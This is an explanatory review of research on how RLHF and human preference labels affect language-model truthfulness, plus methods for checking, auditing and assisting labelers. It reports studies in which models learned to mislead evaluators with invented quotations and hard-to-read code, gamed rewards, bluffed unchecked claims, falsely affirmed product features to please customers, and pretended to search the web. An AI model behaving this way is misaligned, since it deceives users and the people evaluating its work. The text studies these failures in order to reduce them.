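Whether RLHF made this model less truthful depends on the test and on which earlier version it is compared with. Training against the reward model more than doubled the rate of made-up information, from 7.8% to 17.2%, still well below GPT-3's rate. On TruthfulQA, imitation alone produced many more true answers, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative ones such as "I have no comment". Training against the reward model then produced many more answers that were both true and informative.

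OpenAI did not explain why made-up information became more common in the second stage. Labelers may have preferred fuller summaries that included a few unsupported details, which would fit an instruction to put helpfulness first. The imitation-only model may also have written shorter answers, with fewer chances for error.

InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores are probably too high. They came from an automated judge, and the test's creators, Evans, Lin and Hilton, found that it overestimated how truthful and informative the model was. InstructGPT often said that it was hard to give a definite answer because the answer depended on several factors. Such caveats usually accompanied true answers in the judge's training data, but some of InstructGPT's were bogus. When people scored a random sample of its answers, the scores were lower than those in the InstructGPT paper.

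The improvement also varied with model size. The smallest InstructGPT model gave true answers slightly less often than a GPT-3 model of the same size (29.7% versus 31.2%), though more of its answers were both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues add that their customers' prompts probably disadvantaged GPT-3, because the customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models.

These results provide little evidence about claims that labelers would have to look up. A labeler can catch an invented detail in a summary by comparing it with the text in the prompt, so the 41% and 21% figures come from tasks on which checking is unusually easy. TruthfulQA's questions are about popular misconceptions, and many labelers will already know that some of these are false. Neither test focuses on obscure facts, such as the opening date of a small-town bridge. OpenAI also did not train a second model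 on labels that put truth first, so nobody knows whether that would have made InstructGPT more truthful.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A model can also become better at getting people to accept its mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

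For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model learned from an earlier study's human judgments of answers and arguments, and the other from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For APPS, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check instead. It rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

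They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the model's answers from before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model produced each answer. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

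| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The paper highlights rises in false positives of 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY, with the task-specific reward model, and 18.3 on APPS. The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the general reward model, accuracy on QuALITY fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

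Evaluators spent at least as much time checking the model's work after training as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). Llama 2 had made up evidence before training too, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant, but its inventions became more convincing after training. In one case the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

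After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect. The experiment doesn't show how closely those flaws resemble the ones in a commercial developer's labels.

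### What the reward model could not see

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On QuALITY, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could score an argument on whether it sounded right but had no way to check it.

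The policy didn't see much of each story either, because the code cut it off after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% did not contain enough to determine the right answer. On most questions the policy could only guess, and in their reruns it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. Since it could not become more accurate, it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

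They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, Fluri and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes but again withheld the story from the reward model and truncated it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises, did not return. The older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning in the original experiment must therefore have contributed to the original hacking, which they attribute entirely to the missing text. They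 did not test those two factors separately.

Their definition also leaves out part of the original finding, because a policy whose accuracy stays flat while its reward rises may still be getting better at persuading people. Testing this requires human evaluators, and Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Each of their own runs needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which partly explains why they did not repeat more of the original work.

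Wen's team replied that the restrictions were realistic. It said it had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. It also said that popular training software commonly shortens texts and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Fluri and colleagues object that Wen's team mentions neither restriction in the paper and presents its setup as standard practice. They accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive usually is.

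Both sides have a point. A judge without the story is a fair model of a labeler who does not check, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts trouble under that condition. But a developer would not normally hide the text from the policy as well. The runs so far cover only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reward model sees the story | Reward model does not see the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy sees the full story** | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | No run |
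| **Policy sees a short extract** | No run | Accuracy falls slightly (Llama 2) or stays near chance (Llama 3.1) |

We would learn the most about labeling from the combination in the top right corner, where the policy could find the truth but the judge could not confirm it, as when a chatbot has read the town's records and the labeler has not. No one has run that experiment yet. The QuALITY results show what can happen when the judge cannot check the answer and the policy mostly cannot know it, so they don't describe RLHF in general.

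### A shopping assistant that says yes

In another experiment, the model did have the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The paper tested assistants that help people choose between products. The customer could see only the prices, while the assistant also had a table of features, which might show that a phone supports 5G, show that it doesn't, or leave the entry blank.

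Each of the 1,200 original scenarios appeared in all three versions. The question was always whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, so a yes would please the customer most. Liang and colleagues compared two Llama models with copies trained through RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify each claim. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

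| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | Claimed it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's answers matched its information about 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards, counting an admission of ignorance as correct when the entry was blank. After training, it said yes more often in every case, including when the product did have the feature. A test that covered only products with the feature would therefore have shown an improvement.

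Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gave to each option. Their "Bullshit Index" compares these beliefs with what the model claims:

```
BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|
```

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of supporting 5G. If it claims 5G for only the first two, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. If it claims 5G for only the first and third, the index is about 0.86, because its claims are only weakly correlated with its beliefs. A model that consistently lied, claiming 5G for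 only the last two, would also score about 0.01, so the researchers check the correlation's sign.

They conclude that RLHF weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it damaged the beliefs themselves. If so, the model became less honest as well as less truthful, as *Truthful AI* defines those terms. The conclusion depends on treating the multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs, which is a common but indirect method.

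Part of the study used a broader benchmark of 2,400 scenarios and a language model to check for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and true statements meant to mislead. Those results are less certain because people who labeled the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another. The model's labels did match the majority's 70–90% of the time.

The shopping results are large, and the researchers controlled the facts precisely. But the customers could not check a feature before responding, and the training rewarded their immediate satisfaction. A paid labeler with the product table on the screen could have rejected every false yes. The experiment therefore supports a conditional claim much like the one from QuALITY, that training for approval can teach a model to assert things when the people approving cannot check them. The models were also small and are now old, and a search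 found no independent replication.

### When an unchecked claim pays better

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) shows how the size of the reward for verified work affects a model's truthfulness. Bottman and Oblomkov used programmed rewards instead of human labels so they could set exactly what a model earned for an unchecked claim. In their code task, the model read a short program and judged it correct or buggy. "Correct" always earned a fixed reward b, with no check. "Buggy" earned r, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed.

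On a buggy program, then, a bluff always pays b. An honest attempt pays r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding a failing input. Honesty pays better on average when:

```
p · r > b
```

One of their models initially found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. At that rate, with b set at 1, the reward for a proven bug would have to exceed about 1.36 for the model to earn more by being honest.

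This simple rule worked well across seven combinations of model and task. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while most runs that started below it did. Some runs just below the threshold were exceptions because a model that kept trying got better at supplying proof, so the honest answer could begin to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing took over.

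Bottman and Oblomkov added a control to confirm that real checking made the difference. It rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start as real checking. They compared the two on logic puzzles, just below the threshold. Honesty fell at first in all four runs with real checks, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. For labeling, this suggests that a check matters partly because it rewards a model for improving, an effect that a calculation based on average preferences does not include.

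Rewarding the honest answer more than the bluff did not always help. When the honest answer's expected reward was three times as high, two code models misclassified about half of the correct programs as buggy. A developer who told labelers to reward every correction could plausibly get a model that also corrects users who are right.

Before training, the researchers fitted a simple detector to the model's internal activity. After training, the model's honesty fell sharply on one set of logic puzzles, but the detector could still identify the right answer. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that training changed a model's claims more than its beliefs. But the models were small and answered yes-or-no questions, and a labeler's preference is much less predictable than a fixed reward.

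### Falsehoods with other causes

Many of a chatbot's errors originate before preference training. GPT-3 had no preference training, yet its largest version gave false answers to more than 70% of TruthfulQA's questions. A language model learns in pretraining to continue text plausibly, and the web contains many common misconceptions. It also contains many facts that appear only once or twice, such as the opening date of a small bridge. A model can learn to produce a plausible date without learning the correct one. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models would make errors on such rare facts even if the training text contained no mistakes.

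Models can also make things up without any training on preference labels. An early Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters often answered questions with "I'm not sure, but I can look it up for you", followed by what it had supposedly found. Evans and colleagues point out that it had no access to the web. Anthropic had trained this version to behave as though it were always reading a long prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, a technique that doesn't use preference labels. If an RLHF-trained chatbot had behaved the same way, a researcher might have attributed the behavior to labelers not clicking on links.

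The answers that labelers write can also lead a model to state falsehoods, as John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued in an April 2023 talk. Suppose a labeler looks up the bridge and writes "It opened in 1909" for the model to imitate. If the model never learned that date in pretraining, the example teaches it to state a date it does not know. Enough examples like this could teach it to give specific answers whether or not it knows them. More careful fact-checking would not help, because the labeler's answer is already true.

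Schulman assumed that models have some sense of what they know, and thought reinforcement learning might keep them from making things up if the reward penalized it heavily enough. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA results fit this view. Imitation raised the share of true and informative answers by two percentage points, and training on preferences then raised it by another 42. Made-up information was least common after imitation alone, which seems to count against the view. But those results don't really test it, because the prompts supplied the facts and the labelers' answers rarely needed knowledge that the model lacked.

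Tests of factual knowledge can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. A developer who selects models by their scores on tests without a penalty will favor models that guess, whatever the labelers do. A verifier that rewards only right answers during training also favors guessing.

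This cause is easy to confuse with labeling because both can reward a confident guess. A labeler does so by preferring "It opened in 1911" to "I don't know", and a test does so by never penalizing a wrong date. But a labeler could choose "I don't know" after checking the date, whereas the test's scoring rule never favors that answer.

### Guessing rates and labeling

One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If two models each failed on 40 questions out of 100, one that guessed on 60% of those would give 24 wrong answers, and one that guessed on 5% would give two. The number of falsehoods a user will see also depends on how much the model knows. A model that failed on 10 questions and guessed on 60% of them would give six wrong answers, fewer than the nine from a model that failed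 on 60 and guessed on 15%.

Two developers' models can differ in their pretraining data, the answers they were trained to imitate, their verifiers, and the reward they get for abstaining. Any of these could make one model guess more often than the other, so even a large gap in guessing rates would not show whose labelers check facts. Large developers publish so little about their labeling that outsiders usually can't compare guessing rates with the rules labelers followed.

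The most informative experiment would vary only whether labelers check facts. A developer could take one starting model and one set of answer pairs, have some labelers check every claim and others check none, and train a separate reward model and policy on each set of labels. Any reliable difference in how often the two policies stated falsehoods would then be due to checking. Wen and colleagues came closest when they replaced a flawed reward with one based on the correct answers, but labelers who check facts still make mistakes, so their labels would not be as accurate as that reward.

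## Methods for standardising and auditing labels

A developer who tells labelers to check facts still has to find out whether they do. The usual controls, in rough order of use, are to pilot the instructions, screen labelers, mix in gold items, have two people label each pair, settle their disagreements, record reasons and audit a sample. Most of these check whether labelers agree with one another or follow the instructions, so they make labels more truthful only if someone looks up the facts.

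### Piloting and screening

In a pilot, several people label the same small batch, and the developer reads the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose a response dates a small-town bridge to 1911, which is off by two years. If two labelers both look up the date but only one minds the error, the instructions need a rule for judging it, perhaps that a wrong date is serious if the user asked for the date. If they disagree because only one of them looked up the date, the instructions should instead specify when to check.

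Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, describes how companies buy labels from vendors. The buyer and the vendor agree on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

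To screen labelers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank model answers, and set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' judgments on both tasks. They also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

This kind of screening test selects people who judge as the researchers do. It selects for accuracy only if the researchers have checked the answers themselves. Otherwise, a candidate can lose marks for a correct judgement. Screening also didn't noticeably improve agreement among InstructGPT's labelers; the unscreened group agreed with one another slightly more often. A better test for factual work would use pairs of answers that the developer has checked against sources, including some in which the false answer reads better.

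### Gold items

Labelers who check facts during a screening test may stop once they have the job. Gold items can detect this if they look like ordinary work, but a handful isn't enough to separate good labelers from weak ones. Suppose good labelers are right 90% of the time and weak ones 60%. With five gold items and a pass mark of four, 92% of the good labelers pass, but so do 34% of the weak ones. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, 96% of the good labelers pass and only 5% of the weak ones do.

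The choice of test items matters as much as the number. If the true answer is also the better written one, labelers who never check facts will pass. On ten pairs like the one about the bridge, labelers who check would score 9.5 on average, and those who don't would score 3. Items with obvious faults only test whether labelers are paying attention, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they were attentive.

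Gold items work better in projects where the developer supplies the prompts and answers than in open-ended conversations like those Bai and colleagues collected. They also require a correct answer key. A developer who writes the key from memory and makes a mistake will penalize labelers who looked up the right answer.

### Labeling twice and settling disagreements

Having two people label every pair exposes some errors, but not the ones they share. In the bridge example with 20% of labelers checking, two labelers disagree on 49% of pairs, both pick the true answer on 18.5% and both pick the false one on 32.5%. Only the disagreements go to adjudication. If the adjudicator always looks up the date correctly, the true answer gets 67.5% of the final labels, up from 43%. If the adjudicator is no more likely to check than the labelers were, the true answer's share falls to about 40%, the same as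 under a majority vote of three.

Adjudication can therefore reverse the reward model's preference, provided the adjudicator checks facts. Even then, about a third of the final labels in this example are wrong, and nobody has reviewed them because the two labelers agreed on them.

### Weighting labelers by accuracy

Adjudication is expensive. A developer can instead combine labels statistically, giving more weight to more accurate labelers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who were studying disagreements between clinicians.

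Suppose one labeler who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose answer B. A majority vote would pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the labelers err independently, then:

```
A is correct:  0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
B is correct:  0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

P(A) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%
```

It would take six of the weaker labelers to outweigh the stronger one.

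Dawid and Skene's method doesn't require the labelers' accuracies in advance. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's choices, and estimates each labeler's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

Estimating labelers' accuracy by how often they agree with the majority works badly when labelers share an error. Suppose five people label 100 pairs. On 80 of them, everyone picks the true answer. The other 20 involve a popular misconception, and four labelers pick the false answer while the fifth, who looks things up, picks the true one. Judged against the majority, the four look 100% accurate and the fifth 80% accurate, when the reverse is true. Repeating the estimate doesn't correct this, because the four keep outvoting the one who checked.

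The calculation also counts copied opinions as separate evidence. If six labelers who are each right 60% of the time choose B, the formula gives A only a 44% chance, even though the better labeler chose A. But if all six copied their answer from the same chatbot, they have supplied only one opinion, and A's chance is 86%. Gold items with fact-checked answers help with the misconception because they measure accuracy against something other than the majority, but they can't be used to tell who copied from whom.

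### A worked procedure: Cheems

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a labeling operation in unusual detail. The team, which is not the one that ran the QuALITY experiment, built a benchmark and a training dataset for Chinese reward models, using a review process they had already tested for more than six months.

The team employed 29 professional labelers, all with bachelor's degrees, and assigned prompts by expertise and past performance. Each labeler did about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day and could use any tools needed for fact-checking. That is about 12 minutes per comparison, or four minutes per answer, which is not much more than the three minutes that some Bard raters had. But these are averages, so a labeler could spend longer on hard questions and less on easy ones.

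Labels then went through several checks:

1. Two labelers worked on each prompt without seeing each other's choices and had to reach 90% agreement.
2. Where they differed, they discussed the case and settled it by the written guidelines, not by personal judgment.
3. If they couldn't, the case went to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team and finally to the developers of the algorithm.
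4. The delivery team reviewed 30% of the finished labels, the operations team independently reviewed another 30%, and researchers validated the result.
5. The teams agreed on the right labels for certain samples and regularly slipped these into the reviewers' work.

The gold items in the last step tested the reviewers, whom many projects trust without testing. A later reviewer could also reject a label that an earlier reviewer had approved, which gave the earlier reviewer a reason to check carefully.

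If each labeler erred independently and was right more often than wrong, 90% agreement on two-way choices would imply that each was right about 95% of the time. If they shared misconceptions, the same agreement would be much weaker evidence of accuracy. Discussion based on the guidelines can settle whether a wrong date for a bridge's opening matters, but not what the correct date is. To check facts like this, the Cheems team depended on labelers using the tools they were given.

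The truthfulness guideline told labelers to penalize false information, especially on important decisions or sensitive topics, as well as "misleading or unverified information". Labelers scored each answer from 0 to 5. They ranked answers with the same score by overall user preference, without detailed criteria, and then checked the final ranking against the scores. A fluent answer could therefore rank above an accurate one if the labeler had given both a 4.

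Each prompt had five answers, and different labelers compared overlapping sets of three. When the results formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a program merged the three answers into a tie. The original judgments conflicted with the final rankings 20–22% of the time for people and 26–32% of the time for GPT-4o. Merging is a fairly safe way to handle such inconsistency, because a tie between a true and a false answer produces no training pair, whereas a majority vote could produce a wrong one.

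The human labels seem to have justified the extra effort. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels for 3,260 prompts and another on GPT-4o's labels for 27,861. On the open-source half of their own benchmark, the model trained on human labels picked the preferred answer 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the other. That benchmark favors the human labels because it was produced by the same procedure, but the model trained on them also scored higher on RewardBench, an outside test (89.7% to 82.2%). Neither score measures factual accuracy separately. The team also did not rerun the labeling with a step removed, so the results don't show which of the controls mattered.

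### Recording reasons

Cheems labelers also highlighted the parts of an answer they thought were wrong. If a labeler rejects the school-display text about the bridge and highlights the invented flood, an auditor knows what to look up. A link to the labeler's source would be even better, because the auditor could repeat the check.

Written reasons are less reliable as evidence of why someone chose an answer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 labelers' explanations with features that a program found to distinguish the two answers. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most relevant features, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen features. Many explanations were short or vague, and people are often poor at describing their own reasoning.

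### Combining people and AI: Skywork-Reward-V2

The Cheems team relied on people for its benchmark. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small amount of human labeling to guide a very large amount of AI labeling. They kept 26 million of the 40 million existing preference pairs they collected.

Fewer than 20 trained labelers, including some of the researchers, worked on the project over about nine months. They had to use a search engine for any fact-checking, and to have a language model run the code when correctness depended on it. They could consult AI models but not leave the decision to them. If a labeler couldn't tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair. Language models then labeled many more pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The team also repeatedly looked for new pairs like those its reward model had got wrong.

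Liu and colleagues also tested how much the labelers' working conditions mattered. They had the same people label three comparable sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and trained a separate reward model on each set.

| What labelers had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 | — |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
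| AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by as much as 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may not be a real improvement, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way. In a related test, filtering new pairs with AI alone added 0.1 points, while filtering them with people added 2.3.

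This experiment only partly tests what fact-checking does, but the result is in the expected direction. Labelers who only read two answers and chose one added almost nothing to the score. The full protocol introduced search engines, AI assistants and stricter rules together, so the gain can't be credited to fact-checking alone. The score also averages benchmarks that include mathematics, code and safety.

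The new model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 84.6% on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, compared with 69.9% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size and family. It chose correctly on 86.5% of the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, compared with 49.3% for the earlier model. These are big improvements, but the new model also had far more training data.

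To save time, the team had language models mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect before labelers saw them. Labelers still read the answers, but they spent as little as ten seconds on a pair, which isn't long enough to look anything up. A hurried labeler may well accept a false answer that the model marked correct, and the model's mistake then enters the data as a human label.

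The team also checked how well different methods reproduced its human labels. On objective questions, AI alone matched the labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and AI guided by human examples up to 93%. Because the original labelers had used AI tools, the comparison favors methods that also used them. The figures measure agreement with the team's labels rather than factual accuracy.

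### Auditing a sample

An audit estimates how many of the finished labels are wrong. Suppose an auditor draws 300 pairs at random from a dataset, looks up the facts and finds 24 wrong labels:

```
error rate     = 24 / 300 = 8%
standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 1.6 points
95% interval   ≈ 8% ± 1.96 × 1.6 ≈ 5% to 11%
```

An error rate between 5% and 11% means between 5,000 and 11,000 wrong labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. Halving the width of that interval would require auditing four times as many pairs.

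The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditor's mistakes. An auditor who misses half the wrong labels will report 8% when the true rate is about 16%. The auditor therefore has to check facts. If the labeler preferred the false date for the bridge, an auditor who re-labels the pair by the same rules, without looking anything up, will choose the false date and so approve the label 70% of the time, compared with 5% for an auditor who checks. Re-labeling without checking measures reliability, while checking comes much closer to measuring validity.

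A single error rate can also hide where the errors are. If all 24 errors came from the sample's 60 pairs about obscure facts, the error rate for those pairs would be 40%, with an interval of roughly 28% to 52%. A reward model could learn falsehoods about obscure facts even though the overall error rate looks tolerable.

The auditor should also record whether the wrong labels tend to favor one kind of answer, such as the more assertive one. Suppose that one answer in each pair is more assertive, and that it is the true one half the time. If the errors were random, about 12 of the 24 wrong labels would favor the more assertive answer. The chance of 20 or more doing so would be less than one in a thousand, so a count of 20 would point to systematic error, which does more harm than random error at the same rate.

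Cheems's two reviews each covered 30% of the labels. If the samples were independent, about half of all labels received neither review. That's a lot of checking for this field, but Wen and colleagues don't report what share of labels the reviewers found factually wrong.

### Auditing a whole dataset

Nobody can look up every claim in a dataset of hundreds of thousands of pairs, so researchers have built tools that search for suspicious patterns. The reward model in *SEAL* contradicted 26% of Anthropic's labels, or around 42,000 of 160,800 pairs. That is still too many to check by hand, but an auditor could start there. The auditor would also need a random sample, because the error rate among flagged pairs wouldn't apply to the whole dataset.

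Revel and colleagues also measured how features of a text affected the reward model's score. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated each feature's effect. Training on the Anthropic data changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 points to +2.09 and reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so it mostly did what the dataset's creators intended. When the researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by about three percentage points. They warn that using one language model to judge another can become circular.

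*SEAL* needs a list of features to look for, whereas Movva and colleagues use a program to find them. The program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, takes the difference between the two answers in each pair, and learns a small set of recurring differences, usually 32 per dataset. A language model describes each recurring difference in words, and a regression estimates how much it changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

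In the Anthropic data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. In the Reddit data, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, whose participants often discussed contentious subjects, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often. Developers commonly mix such datasets, which can give a reward model contradictory training signals about confidence.

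The Anthropic result fits the mistakes that Bai and colleagues found in their reward model, but it doesn't establish that the labelers were wrong, because some uncertain answers should have just given the fact. The method can't distinguish those answers from ones with justified uncertainty, because the researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, and doubt that their numerical representations capture correctness. The method also explains the Anthropic labels less well than most, capturing about 30% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, compared with an average of 67% across datasets.

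The tool can still help correct labels. Users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, often voted against answers that refused harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. Using the same method for uncertainty would be risky. Reversing every label that went against an uncertain answer would reward "I don't know" even when the model could have answered correctly, so someone would first have to check which answers were justifiably uncertain.

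*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a dataset's preferences into a short list of written principles, which a developer could compare with the labeling instructions. If the instructions put accuracy first but the recovered principles are all about directness and detail, the labelers have probably been following different rules. In tests by Movva and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 43 of the 50 features from their own method.

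### When the shared rule is wrong

Standardising labels is risky because a bad rule that every labeler follows puts the same error into every label it covers. Without a shared rule, labelers would at least make different mistakes.

Suppose labelers without guidance prefer the answer with the right date for the bridge 60% of the time. The developer then adds a rule to ignore date errors of less than five years. Labelers now choose by tone, and they prefer the answer with the right date only 30% of the time. Agreement between labelers rises from 52% to 58%, so a developer who watched only agreement would think the rule had helped.

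The Cheems guidelines require answers to be accurate and to adhere to "core socialist values". An accurate answer about a politically sensitive event might break the second requirement while a false one satisfied it. More consistent labeling would more reliably teach the reward model to favor whichever requirement labelers put first. AI labeling can extend a rule to far more data. In Skywork-Reward-V2, fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs helped determine which of tens of millions of others to keep.

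A bad written rule can lead many labelers into the same error, but that is a better argument for auditing than for leaving labelers to their own habits. Labelers can share a bias without any rule, such as a preference for assertive answers, and nobody can look up a habit and amend it. A developer who finds a bad written rule can change it and redo the affected labels, if the dataset records which version of the rules applied to each label. The audit has to compare labels with the facts, because every label that follows a bad rule will pass an audit that only checks labels against the rules.

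Standardising how labelers check claims is safer than standardising what they conclude. An instruction such as "Open the cited page before choosing" is unlikely to favor any particular falsehood, but it can still fail if the page is wrong, or if all the labelers consult the same reference work and it repeats a false statistic.

### Disclosing how labels were made

Outsiders can find a bad rule only if the developer publishes it. Gilbert and others proposed standardised documentation in *Reward reports for reinforcement learning* (2023), which Revel and colleagues cite as one response to the structural problems of reward models. Revel and colleagues also suggest that datasets label features such as eloquence alongside the preferences, so that readers can test whether the preferences are consistent. Chalkidis found little about labeling in large developers' recent documents, so these developers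 don't seem to follow any common standard for it.

For truthfulness, the most useful disclosures would be the instructions with their order of priority, how often labelers looked something up, their scores on fact-checked gold items, and the error rate an auditor found, with an explanation of how the auditor checked.

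## Methods for helping labelers verify claims

Even a conscientious labeler can't research every claim in two long answers. Developers have tried four ways to make the job easier, and each leaves the labeler with something different to judge. They have had the model quote its sources, shown labelers an AI system's assessment of the answer, split the answer into short claims and checked each one, and rewarded factual accuracy separately from people's preferences.

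| Method | What the labeler still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Quoted sources | Whether the quotation supports the claim, and whether the source is reliable |
| AI explanation or critique | Whether the AI's assessment is right |
| Checking one claim at a time | Whether each claim matches the evidence, unless a program does the checking |
| Separate reward for facts | Only which answer is better in other respects |

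### Quoted sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, save passages from the pages it visited and write an answer that cited them. Labelers then compared two answers to the same question, each shown with its saved passages. The passages were meant to spare labelers a "difficult and subjective process of independent research". In the bridge example, instead of looking up the opening date, the labeler would read a passage and decide whether it supported the answer. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging support is easier than deciding whether a claim is true, and that labelers agree on it more often.

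The best WebGPT model answered 75% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, and 54% both truthfully and informatively. GPT-3 did worse on both measures. But WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Labelers also see only the passages the model chose. Nakano and colleagues warn that this kind of training encourages a model to pick evidence that labelers will find convincing, even if it misrepresents the evidence as a whole. They add that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so labelers may find a false answer harder to reject when it has a citation.

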